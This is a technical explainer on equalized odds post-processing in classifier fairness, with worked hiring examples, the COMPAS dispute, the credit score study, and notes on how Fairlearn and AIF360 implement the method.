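# Equalized odds post-processing and its calibrated variant: how fixing one fairness measure can worsen others

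## Error rates, base rates and the measures that compete

Equalized odds post-processing changes the decisions of a trained classifier so that its mistakes fall at the same rates on different groups of people, such as men and women. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the method with loans, promotions and college admissions in mind. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) adapted it to systems that output a probability instead of a yes or no. This calibrated variant keeps the probabilities accurate within each group but equalizes only one measure of error. People also judge decision systems by other measures, such as how many members of each group receive a "yes" and how often a "yes" is correct, and improving one measure can worsen another.

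### Classifiers, scores and thresholds

A binary classifier is a rule that takes the facts on file about a person and returns one of two answers. A bank, for instance, might use one to predict from income and credit history whether an applicant will repay a loan. Y is the true outcome, with Y = 1 if it is positive (the applicant repays) and Y = 0 if it is negative. D is the decision, with D = 1 for "yes" and D = 0 for "no".

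Most classifiers base the decision on a score S, which rises with the estimated chance of a positive outcome. The bank picks a threshold and lends to everyone whose score exceeds it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) explain in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, that a threshold of 1/2 gives the fewest mistakes when the score is the true probability. The best threshold changes when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. In their lending example, a bad loan costs the bank six times what a good loan earns, so lending is profitable only when the chance of repayment is above 6/7, about 0.86.

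A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, across which fairness is measured, and a group is the set of people who share one value of it. A group's base rate, written μ, is the share of its members whose true outcome is positive. Removing the protected attribute from a model's inputs does little to make it treat groups alike, because other inputs carry much of the same information. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter from Stanford's MSE 125 course, includes a simulation of 5,000 people in which one variable is a proxy for the attribute, roughly as ZIP code is for race. The two groups' average predictions differed by 0.105 when the model's inputs included the attribute and by 0.147 when it had only the proxy. Checking how a classifier treats two groups therefore requires looking at its outputs.

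### Four counts for each group

The confusion matrix sorts people into four groups by outcome and decision. Among people with a positive outcome, those who receive a "yes" are true positives (TP) and those who receive a "no" are false negatives (FN). Among people with a negative outcome, those who receive a "yes" are false positives (FP) and those who receive a "no" are true negatives (TN).

Suppose an employer screens 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. Half of A would do the job well, so μ is 0.5, and a fifth of B would, so μ is 0.2. The screening classifier produces these invented counts:

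| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, "yes" (TP) | 400 | 120 |
| Qualified, "no" (FN) | 100 | 80 |
| Unqualified, "yes" (FP) | 100 | 80 |
| Unqualified, "no" (TN) | 400 | 720 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Every rate in the next table comes from these eight numbers. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives a "yes". The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified people who receive a "yes", and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified people who do. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of "yes" decisions that are correct, and the negative predictive value is the share of "no" decisions that are correct.

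| Quantity | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| TPR | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| FPR | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| PPV | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Error rate | (FP + FN) / all | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The TPR and the PPV are equal in each group only because this employer selects exactly as many people from each group as are qualified. Lowering the threshold raises both the TPR and the FPR. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots one against the other across all thresholds.

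The term "false positive" can mislead because the error helps the person in some settings and harms them in others. In hiring, a false positive is a job offer to an unqualified applicant, who benefits from the mistake. In criminal justice, the positive outcome is usually a new arrest and the positive prediction is a high-risk rating, so a false positive is a person whom the court may detain even though they would not have been rearrested. Barocas and colleagues call this reversal a frequent source of confusion.

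### What each measure compares

Demographic parity means that the selection rate, P(D = 1), is the same in every group. The groups then receive the good (or the burden) equally often, whatever their outcomes. The difference between the selection rates is the demographic parity gap, here 0.3. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) lists reasons to leave the outcome out of the measure. One decision may be better for everyone who receives it, as release from jail is. Outcomes may also be recorded less accurately for one group than for another, which makes any rate that depends on those records less reliable.

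Hardt and colleagues criticized demographic parity for two reasons. It allows a firm to choose qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages selected match. It also rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. For example, with perfect foresight the invented employer would select 500 people from A and 200 from B, and the gap in selection rates would still be 0.3.

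Equalized odds requires that people with the same true outcome have the same chance of a "yes" regardless of group. Both the true positive rate (TPR), P(D = 1 | Y = 1), and the false positive rate (FPR), P(D = 1 | Y = 0), must therefore match across groups. A perfect classifier always satisfies it. The screening classifier fails both conditions, with a TPR difference of 0.2 and an FPR difference of 0.1. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the user guide to a widely used fairness toolkit, takes the larger difference as the equalized odds gap, which here is 0.2.

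Equal opportunity relaxes equalized odds by requiring equal TPR but not equal FPR, so qualified people have the same chance of selection in each group. Fairlearn's guide recommends it where a false negative does much more harm than a false positive. Both criteria treat the recorded outcome as a measure of merit. If supervisors rate one group's work unfairly, equalizing error rates against those ratings does little good.

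Predictive parity conditions on the decision instead of the outcome. It requires equal PPV, so that P(Y = 1 | D = 1) is the same in every group and a "yes" is equally trustworthy for each. In the example, 20 percent of the people selected from A turn out to be unqualified, compared with 40 percent of those selected from B. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* associates error rates with the viewpoint of the people being judged, who know what they did or would have done, and predictive values with that of the decision maker, who has only the prediction to go on at the time.

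The corresponding condition for scores is calibration within groups: P(Y = 1 | S = p) = p in each group, for every score p. If 100 people in a group receive a score of 0.6, about 60 of them should have the positive outcome. Pleiss and colleagues explain that calibration matters to users because if a score of 0.6 stands for different risks in different groups, a judge has a reason to take race into account when reading it. Ordinary training often achieves calibration with little extra work. Barocas and colleagues fitted a standard model to census income data from California, Texas and Florida, without any fairness step, and found its scores close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups.

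A calibrated score does not guarantee predictive parity after thresholding. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, everyone above it in group A might score 0.9 and everyone above it in group B might score 0.6. If the scores are calibrated in both groups, the PPV is 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B.

Probability scores also need their own versions of the error rates, because a score of 0.3 is neither right nor wrong. Pleiss and colleagues define the generalized false positive rate as the mean score of everyone whose true outcome is negative, E[S | Y = 0], and the generalized false negative rate as one minus the mean score of everyone whose true outcome is positive, E[1 − S | Y = 1]. Both rates include people regardless of the decision they receive. If the only two unqualified applicants have scores of 0.1 and 0.5, the generalized false positive rate is 0.3. When every score is 0 or 1, the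 generalized rates equal the ordinary ones.

In the example, overall accuracy favors B, while most of the other measures favor A. The classifier has a lower error rate in B (0.16) than in A (0.20), although qualified members of B fare worse. This is because B has a low base rate, so an employer who rejected everyone in B would have an error rate of only 0.20. The classifier improves on rejecting everyone by 4 percentage points in B and by 30 in A. Better tuning cannot reconcile all the measures, because equal false positive and false negative rates are mathematically incompatible with equal predictive values when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

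### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial score from 1 to 10 that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. In 2016 ProPublica and Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, publicly disagreed about whether it was biased. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted every score of 5 or more as higher risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS rated 805 of 1,795 black defendants (45 percent) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23 percent) higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28 percent of black and 48 percent of white defendants low risk. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that it was equally predictive for both groups, and in ProPublica's own tables the PPV was 63 percent for black and 59 percent for white defendants.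 Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, found that reoffending rates were also similar among defendants with the same score. Of those who scored seven, 61 percent of black and 60 percent of white defendants reoffended. Both sides had calculated correctly, but ProPublica was comparing error rates while Northpointe was comparing predictive values. The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom ProPublica consulted for its answer to Northpointe, thought such a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

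Researchers still use ProPublica's data, but Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, traced a processing error that inflated the two-year reoffending rate to 45.1 percent. A corrected cutoff date gives 36.2 percent. The error distorts the predictive values but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, because each error rate is calculated only from people with one outcome, while a predictive value combines people with both. If group B in the hiring example had 400 qualified members instead of 200, with the same TPR and the same 80 false positives, its PPV would rise from 0.6 to 0.75.

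### Three places to intervene

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the three usual ways to reduce a gap between groups. Pre-processing reweights the training examples or transforms the features before training. Training-time methods add a fairness constraint to the training objective. Post-processing changes a trained model's outputs without retraining it, often by giving each group its own threshold.

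Training-time methods can preserve the most accuracy, according to Barocas and colleagues, because the developer takes the fairness criterion into account while optimizing the model. But these methods typically fit only certain kinds of model, and they require the raw data and the training pipeline, which a hospital or court that buys a score from a vendor doesn't have. Even a firm that built its own model may not want to change a complicated pipeline, which is the reason Hardt and colleagues gave for making the correction after training. The common objection to post-processing is that it uses group membership openly, so two people with the same score may face different thresholds.

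Post-processing is also limited because adjusting the outputs adds no new information about anybody. One way it can close a gap is by levelling down, which makes the better-served group worse off without making anyone better off. The calibrated variant withholds predictions for randomly chosen members of the better-served group, replacing their scores with the group's base rate. If B were that group, an applicant with a score of 0.9 could instead be given B's base rate of 0.2.

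To build an equalized odds post-processing rule for a yes-or-no classifier, a developer needs only the eight counts in the first table above, estimated from past cases with known outcomes. Applying the rule to a new applicant requires only the classifier's answer and the applicant's group.

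## How equalized odds post-processing changes a classifier's decisions

Hardt and colleagues call the adjusted classifier a derived predictor. It computes each new decision using only the model's output, the person's group and, where necessary, weighted randomness. The developer looks for the derived predictor with the smallest expected loss among those with equal TPR and equal FPR across groups, where the loss is the penalty the developer assigns to each kind of mistake. At least one such predictor always exists, because refusing everybody gives every group a TPR and an FPR of zero, but a useful one is harder to find.

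### Flipping yes-or-no decisions

When the model outputs only "yes" or "no", four probabilities describe any such rule. In the hiring example, an applicant from group A whom the classifier accepts keeps the "yes" with probability a₁, and one whom it rejects is switched to "yes" with probability a₀. The corresponding probabilities for group B are b₁ and b₀. Setting a₁ = b₁ = 1 and a₀ = b₀ = 0 reproduces the original decisions.

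A qualified person ends up with a "yes" either by keeping one or by gaining one, and the same is true of an unqualified person. For group A this gives:

new TPR = TPR × a₁ + (1 − TPR) × a₀

new FPR = FPR × a₁ + (1 − FPR) × a₀

Each group can be shown as a point on a graph, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical. Refusing everyone puts the group at (0, 0), and accepting everyone puts it at (1, 1). Keeping every decision leaves it at its original point, and reversing every decision moves it to (1 − FPR, 1 − TPR). Intermediate probabilities average these four corners, so derived predictors can reach every point in the four-sided figure between them (their convex hull) and none outside it, as Hardt and colleagues proved.

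Equalized odds requires all groups to share the same point, so that point must lie in every group's figure. The new error rates and the expected loss are linear in the four probabilities. Finding the best shared point is therefore a linear program, which minimizes a linear function under linear constraints, and standard software can solve it quickly. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019) point out in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* that several sets of probabilities can tie for the smallest loss. Two developers with identical data may therefore end up with different rules.

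### The hiring example solved

The screening classifier starts at FPR 0.2 and TPR 0.8 in group A, and at FPR 0.1 and TPR 0.6 in group B. The two constraints are:

0.8a₁ + 0.2a₀ = 0.6b₁ + 0.4b₀ (equal TPR)

0.2a₁ + 0.8a₀ = 0.1b₁ + 0.9b₀ (equal FPR)

Suppose that both kinds of mistake cost the same, so that the loss is simply the number of mistakes. Refusing all 2,000 applicants would produce 700 of them, one for each qualified person. Accepting a set of people removes one mistake for every qualified member and adds one for every unqualified member. The 500 people whom the classifier accepts from A include 400 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants, so accepting them all removes 300 mistakes on balance. The same subtraction for the other three sets gives:

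mistakes = 700 − 300a₁ + 300a₀ − 40b₁ + 640b₀

The original decisions make 360 mistakes, an error rate of 18 percent.

In a drawing, the solution is the point where the upper edges of the two figures cross. A's upper edge runs from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.8) along the line TPR = 4 × FPR, then rises more slowly to (1, 1). B's upper edge runs from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.6), then follows the line TPR = 5/9 + (4/9) × FPR to (1, 1). A's first segment crosses B's second segment where 4 × FPR = 5/9 + (4/9) × FPR, which gives an FPR of 5/32 (about 0.156) and a TPR of 5/8 (0.625).

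This crossing is the shared point with the fewest errors. The applicants include 1,300 unqualified and 700 qualified people, so raising the FPR reduces total errors only if the TPR rises more than 13/7, or about 1.86, times as fast. The TPR rises 4 times as fast as the FPR to the left of the crossing, but only 4/9 times as fast to the right.

The flip probabilities follow from where the crossing lies on each edge. For A, it is 25/32 of the way from (0, 0) to the original point, so a₁ = 25/32 and a₀ = 0. The rule turns 7/32 of A's "yes" decisions, about 21.9 percent, into "no". For B, the crossing is 1/16 of the way from the original point to (1, 1), so b₁ = 1 and b₀ = 1/16. The rule turns 6.25 percent of B's "no" decisions into "yes". The expected results are:

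| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, "yes" | 400 | 312.5 | 120 | 125 |
| Qualified, "no" | 100 | 187.5 | 80 | 75 |
| Unqualified, "yes" | 100 | 78.1 | 80 | 125 |
| Unqualified, "no" | 400 | 421.9 | 720 | 675 |
| TPR | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.6 | 0.625 |
| FPR | 0.2 | 0.156 | 0.1 | 0.156 |
| Error rate | 0.20 | 0.266 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Total error rises from 18 percent to about 23.3 percent. A's TPR falls by 17.5 percentage points and B's rises by 2.5, so most of the convergence comes from A. In B, 50 rejected applicants are now accepted, but only 5 of them are qualified, because the coin picks at random from a pool in which nine out of ten are unqualified. B's error rate is now 20 percent, the same as if the employer rejected everyone in B. Selection rates and predictive values also change, as the next two sections show.

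Equal opportunity does not require equal FPRs, so it loses less accuracy. The best rule then leaves B's decisions unchanged and changes a quarter of A's "yes" decisions to "no". Both groups have a TPR of 0.6, and the FPR is 0.15 for A and 0.1 for B. The error rate is 21.75 percent.

### Thresholds for each group

A score allows finer adjustments than a yes-or-no label. Each group has its own ROC curve, and a developer can move each group along its curve by setting a separate threshold for it. But thresholds alone achieve equalized odds only where the curves cross. The curves may meet only at the two ends, where the classifier rejects or accepts everyone, and a crossing elsewhere may still be a poor tradeoff between false positives and false negatives.

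Hardt and colleagues use a randomized threshold to reach points below a group's ROC curve. The developer picks two thresholds for the group and a probability p. People who score above the higher threshold get a "yes", people below the lower one get a "no", and people in between get a "yes" with probability p. Suppose a threshold of 0.7 gives a group an FPR of 0.1 and a TPR of 0.5, and a threshold of 0.5 gives it an FPR of 0.3 and a TPR of 0.8. Setting p to 0.5 then gives the group an FPR of 0.2 and a TPR of 0.65, midway between the two points. Two thresholds are enough to reach any point in the convex hull of the curve. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) chooses each group's error rates inside this region directly, without searching over thresholds.

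The points that every group can reach lie under all the curves and above the diagonal, which represents random decisions that ignore the score. At each FPR, the lowest curve determines the highest TPR that all groups can share. The problem is no longer a linear program because the boundaries are curved, but a simple numerical search finds the optimum.

Equal opportunity requires only that the groups have equal true positive rates (TPRs). If each group's ROC curve is continuous, it passes through every TPR from 0 to 1, so the developer doesn't need to randomize decisions. The developer picks a target TPR, finds the threshold in each group that produces it, and then searches for the target with the lowest loss.

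That exemption depends on the curve being continuous. In the hiring example, the employer has only labels, so it must reject a randomly chosen quarter of A's accepted applicants. Finite data cause a milder form of the same problem, because the curve is then a series of separate points. In an example from Fairlearn's guide, post-processing equalizes the TPR between women and men in a model of hospital readmission. The resulting rule predicts readmission for every woman who scores above 0.110, and with probability 0.371 for women who score between 0.096 and 0.110. For men, the rule is almost a single threshold at 0.104.

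### What the target rewards

A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, so a firm that improves its predictions also moves toward the fairness target. Hardt and colleagues' more distinctive argument is that a firm under this constraint cannot compensate for poor predictions about one group by predicting well for another, because the lowest ROC curve limits performance for every group.

The hiring example shows this. Suppose the employer can pay for better data on only one group, which would raise the classifier's TPR in that group by 10 percentage points and leave the FPR unchanged. Without a fairness constraint, the improvement would prevent 50 mistakes in A or 20 in B, so the employer would invest in A. Under equalized odds, solving the program again shows that it would prevent about 19 mistakes if made in A and 38 if made in B, so the employer would invest in B instead.

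Hardt and colleagues describe this as moving the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision maker, who can do something about it. A firm that only maximizes profit may decide that predicting well for a small group isn't worth the expense. Under equalized odds, the firm's loss from neglecting that group does not shrink with the group's size. The argument depends on the firm being able to get better data and bearing the losses the constraint causes. In the example, much of the loss falls on the 87.5 qualified applicants from A who lose their offers. Hardt and colleagues recommend post-processing only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

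### How good the result can be

Let S* be the best possible score, the true probability of a positive outcome given everything in a person's file, including their group. Hardt and colleagues proved that if a developer starts from S* and adjusts afterwards, the best derived predictor is as good as any equalized odds predictor, including those that use the whole file.

The proof starts with any classifier that satisfies equalized odds and uses an applicant's full file. It replaces each new applicant's file with one drawn at random from people in the same group with the same S*, then applies the classifier to that file. People who share a group and a value of S* have the same chance of a positive outcome, whatever else their files contain, so the swap leaves every error rate and the expected loss unchanged. The new procedure uses only the applicant's S* and group, so it is a derived predictor.

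Nobody has S* in practice, and a second theorem covers scores that only approximate it. For each combination of group and true outcome, compare the share of people above a given threshold under the actual score and under S*. Let d be the largest difference over all thresholds and combinations. For a loss between 0 and 1, some equalized odds predictor derived from the actual score satisfies:

expected loss ≤ loss of the best equalized odds predictor + 2√2 × d

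If d is 0.01, the extra error is at most about 2.8 percentage points. Once d exceeds about 0.35, the bound is above 100 percentage points and therefore uninformative. A developer who does not know S* cannot measure d directly. The bound is also relative to the best predictor that satisfies equalized odds, so the error may still be much higher than the original classifier's. The theorem concerns scores, and labels like those in the hiring example contain less information than scores. A later section covers whether training with the constraint does better.

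Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, asked when a classifier can satisfy equalized odds exactly. They first considered deterministic classifiers, which always give the same answer to the same file. Such a classifier satisfies equalized odds only if the files that get a "yes" include the same share of qualified people in every group, and the same share of unqualified people. If the decision rule does not happen to fit the data in this way, collecting more data does not help.

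Tang and Zhang proved that when post-processing can use randomness, it can always turn an informative classifier into a predictor that satisfies equalized odds and still carries some information. The likely geometric reason is that if the classifier is informative about each group, every group's figure includes some area just above the diagonal, and these areas overlap.

Satisfying equalized odds does not ensure that predictions are good. Tang and Zhang note that the post-processed classifier performs no better than the original did on the group it predicted least well, and often worse. The TPR minus the FPR is a simple measure of how well a classifier separates the qualified from the unqualified. In the hiring example, it was 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B before post-processing and about 0.47 for both afterward. When Tang and Zhang compared several methods on real data, all using logistic regression,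 Hardt and colleagues' procedure left the smallest violation of equalized odds but did not have the lowest test error.

### The credit score study

Hardt and colleagues tested their definitions on 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk credit scores from 2003, which range from 300 to 850. They counted a person as defaulting if that person fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account in the following 18 to 24 months. The groups were Asian, black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic. The positive outcome is not defaulting, so a qualified person is one who would not default.

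They modelled a lender that profits whenever the chance of no default exceeds 82 percent, which corresponds to the common cutoff of 620 for prime-rate loans. A bad loan then costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as a missed good one. They found the most profitable rule under each of five policies:

| Policy | What must be equal across groups | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing | 100% |
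| Race blind | Score threshold | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | TPR | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | TPR and FPR | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | 69.8% |

Under the maximum-profit and race-blind policies, black people who would not default had a much harder time qualifying for loans than others who would not default. Demographic parity reversed that disadvantage. Equal opportunity removed the disadvantage at a cost of 7.2 percent of the maximum profit, while equalized odds cost 19.8 percent.

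Equal opportunity and equalized odds lead to different lending decisions because the scores predicted default best for white borrowers. Under equal opportunity, the lender can use that accuracy to turn away a larger share of white defaulters than of other defaulters. Under equalized odds, the lender cannot do this, because defaulters in every group must be equally likely to get loans. In effect, its predictions for every group can be only as accurate as those for the group whose defaults are hardest to predict. The lender therefore lends more cautiously, which makes it slightly harder in every group for people who would not default to get a loan.

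Hardt and colleagues calculated the profits from the distribution of scores and the default rate at each score; no lender ran these policies. They counted default on any account rather than on a particular new loan because the higher default rate (18 percent against about 2 percent at the cutoff) shows the difference between equalized odds and equal opportunity more clearly. The percentages therefore describe this model and should not be used as general estimates of how these policies affect profit.

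### What the method needs

Fitting the rule requires only totals, so an organization can do it without sharing individual records. But the totals depend on true outcomes, which can be hard to obtain. An employer rarely learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed, and without that information it cannot fill in four of the eight counts.

The counts must also be large enough to estimate the rates reliably. The theory assumes that the developer knows the true rates, but in practice a rule that equalizes the rates in one sample may not equalize them in another. Putzel (2022) tested a larger version of the linear program, with 18 or 50 terms depending on the dataset, on data not used to fit it. With 22,406 records on the bar exam, the disparity between groups fell from 0.11 to 0.01 and accuracy fell from 88 to 83 percent. With 1,885 records on cannabis use, the disparity grew from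 0.07 to 0.16 and accuracy fell from 74 to 61 percent.

The rule requires each person's group membership at decision time. The Alan Turing Institute's *Equalised Odds Post-Processing* cautions that this information may be unavailable or illegal to use. Fairlearn's guide adds that separate rules for each group might count as disparate treatment under US anti-discrimination law or direct discrimination under EU law.

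Group labels can also be wrong. Awasthi and colleagues studied labels that contain errors when the developer fits the rule but are correct when the rule is in use, as could happen if a company guessed the sex of past customers but asks new applicants directly. They proved that the method still cannot widen either the TPR gap or the FPR gap if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same true group and outcome, errors in the group label must be unrelated to the classifier's prediction. Second, for each outcome, the two groups' mislabelling rates must each be below 1 and add up to no more than 1.

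Random errors in group labels make the groups look more alike than they are, so the method corrects too little. If half of the labels in each group are wrong, they carry no information about group membership, so the classifier appears fair and the method normally leaves it unchanged. With fewer errors, the result falls between the original classifier and the full correction. A weaker correction usually reduces accuracy less, although Awasthi and colleagues proved this only for a balanced special case and found small exceptions outside it.

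Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on survey data about drug use from 1,885 people, guessing each person's gender from two personality traits. The guesses were wrong 40 percent of the time, so the two mislabelling rates added up to about 0.8. For amphetamine use, the TPR gap fell from 0.085 to 0.076 and the FPR gap from 0.106 to 0.065. The error rate rose from 0.317 to 0.339, and to 0.352 when they fitted the rule with true gender. But for cannabis use, the FPR gap grew from 0.052 to 0.073. They attributed this to the small sample, and the gap also grew when they used true gender.

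Violating the first condition is more dangerous. Awasthi and colleagues also corrupted the group labels in the COMPAS data and in Adult, a census dataset on income. In some runs, they corrupted the labels only of people the classifier had misclassified. In Adult, even a moderate number of these label errors made the bias much larger. A developer who infers race or sex from the same information the classifier uses therefore cannot rely on the guarantee.

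### Fairlearn and AIF360

Researchers still commonly start with randomized post-processing. For example, *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) uses it to equalize error rates before turning to predictive parity. Two widely used toolkits implement the method differently, and the differences affect the results.

Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer normally works on scores and handles any number of groups. Before version 0.10, its default setting used a classifier's yes-or-no labels instead, so results from older versions may come from this cruder form of the method. Fairlearn's reference page lists two goals under equalized odds, accuracy and balanced accuracy (the average of the TPR and one minus the FPR). The tool tries a grid of FPR values, 1,000 by default, and requires the groups' TPRs and FPRs to match exactly on the fitting data. The package behind socialfoundations'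 *Achieving equalized odds on real-world ACS data (ACSIncome)* lets the user accept a small gap.

Fairlearn also randomizes decisions for different people than the credit score study did, although both methods can produce the same group rates. In that study, Hardt and colleagues tossed coins only for people whose scores fell between two thresholds, which they chose so that this range contained the fewest people. For a group whose ROC curve is too high, Fairlearn ignores the scores of a randomly chosen share of the group and tosses a coin for each of them. In its readmission example with race as the protected attribute, the share is 44.5 percent for Asian patients and 7.1 percent for white patients, and the coin predicts readmission 51.1 percent of the time. An Asian patient whose score is below every threshold therefore has about a 23 percent chance of a readmission prediction, compared with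 about 4 percent for a white patient with such a score.

*AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) introduced IBM's toolkit, AIF360. Its equalized odds tool solves the linear program for yes-or-no labels and compares two groups, one "privileged" and one "unprivileged". IBM's *eq_odds_postprocessing.py* (2018) minimizes the sum of the groups' FPRs minus the sum of their TPRs, which does not depend on how many people are qualified. In the hiring example, this gives the same solution as minimizing the number of mistakes. If unqualified applicants outnumbered qualified ones by more than four to one and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, refusing everyone would produce the fewest mistakes, but AIF360 would still select the crossing point.

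AIF360 also flips a fixed share of the decisions in each batch, rounded down, whereas Hardt and colleagues' rule decides at random whether to flip each person's decision. With the hiring solution, AIF360 would flip no acceptances from A in a batch that had fewer than five. An employer that ran the tool on one applicant at a time would get the original decisions back, so the original gaps would remain.

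In an older release, the code in IBM's *Source code for aif360.algorithms.postprocessing.eq_odds_postprocessing* (2018) mistakenly used each group's share of the sample where the equal-rates constraints require the group's base rate. In the hiring example, where each group makes up half of the sample, this error would leave B unchanged and cut A's TPR to 0.24, widening the TPR gap from 0.2 to 0.36. A changelog on Safety CLI lists a fix to the base rate computation, but studies that used the older code may have tested a different constraint from the one they named.

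## What equal error rates do to selection rates

In the hiring example, equalizing the error rates also brought the selection rates closer together. Group A's rate fell from 0.50 to about 0.39 and group B's rose from 0.20 to 0.25, so the demographic parity gap shrank from 0.30 to about 0.14. But with a different classifier and the same base rates, equalizing the error rates can make equal selection rates unequal. A short calculation shows which way the gap will move.

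### The gap after the fix

A group's selection rate combines its qualified members, who receive a "yes" at the TPR, with its unqualified members, who receive one at the FPR:

selection rate = μ × TPR + (1 − μ) × FPR = FPR + μ × (TPR − FPR)

Under equalized odds the groups share one TPR and one FPR. Subtracting B's selection rate from A's therefore leaves:

demographic parity gap = (TPR − FPR) × (μ of A − μ of B)

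In the hiring example, both groups have a true positive rate of 0.625 and a false positive rate of 0.156, and their base rates differ by 0.3. Their selection rates therefore differ by (0.625 − 0.156) × 0.3, or about 0.14.

Under equalized odds, the gap in selection rates between two groups is zero only if their base rates match or the TPR equals the FPR. If the TPR equals the FPR, qualified and unqualified people are equally likely to be selected, so the decisions carry no information about who is qualified. When base rates differ, any classifier that satisfies equalized odds and does better than chance selects a larger share of the group with the higher base rate.

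The fix widens the gap in selection rates if the gap was smaller than this product beforehand, and narrows it if the gap was larger. The developer has to solve the linear program to find the shared TPR and FPR, but knows beforehand that the shared TPR minus FPR cannot exceed the lower of the two groups' original values. In the hiring example, the lower value was 0.5, so the final gap could be at most 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and a gap that started at 0.30 had to shrink.

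In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) proved a looser upper bound that doesn't depend on the classifier. Because TPR minus FPR is never more than 1, the gap in selection rates under equalized odds never exceeds the difference in base rates. They describe this as achieving equalized odds without affecting demographic parity, but they are comparing against a perfect classifier, whose gap equals the difference in base rates. The gap can still grow relative to the developer's original classifier.

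### A classifier that starts with equal selection rates

Suppose the employer again screens 1,000 applicants from each group, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, but uses a different classifier. It has a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.1 in group A, and a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.2 in group B. The selection rates are:

A: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30

B: 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30

Demographic parity holds exactly, but the equalized odds gap is 0.2. The employer could have produced such a classifier in an earlier attempt at demographic parity, by lowering the threshold for B until the selection rates matched.

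The best shared point is again where the upper edges of the two groups' figures cross. B's upper edge starts along the line TPR = 3.5 × FPR. Beyond its original point, A's upper edge follows TPR = 4/9 + (5/9) × FPR. The lines meet at an FPR of 8/53 (about 0.151) and a TPR of 28/53 (about 0.528). The highest TPR that both groups can reach rises 3.5 times as fast as the FPR to the left of the crossing and 5/9 times as fast to the right. The break-even rate is still 13/7, which lies between these two slopes, so the crossing gives the fewest mistakes.

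To reach it, the rule turns 3/53 of A's "no" decisions into "yes" (5.7 percent) and 13/53 of B's "yes" decisions into "no" (24.5 percent). The expected results are:

| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, "yes" | 250 | 264.2 | 140 | 105.7 |
| Unqualified, "yes" | 50 | 75.5 | 160 | 120.8 |
| TPR | 0.5 | 0.528 | 0.7 | 0.528 |
| FPR | 0.1 | 0.151 | 0.2 | 0.151 |
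| Selection rate | 0.30 | 0.340 | 0.30 | 0.226 |
| Error rate | 0.30 | 0.311 | 0.22 | 0.215 |

The demographic parity gap rises from zero to about 0.113, or (0.528 − 0.151) × 0.3. Group B receives about 74 fewer offers, including 34 fewer to qualified applicants. Total error rises only from 26.0 to 26.3 percent, so an employer tracking only accuracy and the equalized odds gap would see an improvement with almost no loss of accuracy.

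Splitting the original gap into three parts explains why the two classifiers behave so differently:

gap = (μ of A − μ of B) × (TPR − FPR in B) + μ of A × (TPR of A − TPR of B) + (1 − μ of A) × (FPR of A − FPR of B)

For the first classifier, the parts are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, which total 0.30. For the second, they are 0.15, −0.10 and −0.05, which total zero. Equalized odds removes the second and third parts and leaves only the base-rate part, recalculated at the shared error rates. With the first classifier, the differences in error rates favored A and widened the gap, so removing them narrowed it. With the second, they favored B and had been cancelling the effect of the base rates.

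### The four-fifths convention

Many audits compare selection rates by their ratio instead of their difference. Under the four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80 percent of the most-favored group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, notes that the rule has become a general convention in fairness research, but that it is an employment guideline and US lending law does not adopt it. Its official standing in employment may soon change too, since the agency was close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring and had sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*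 (October 2026).

Post-processing lowers the second classifier's selection-rate ratio from 1 to 0.226 / 0.340, or about 0.67, so it no longer passes the four-fifths test. The first classifier's ratio improves from 0.40 to 0.64, but it fails the test both before and after.

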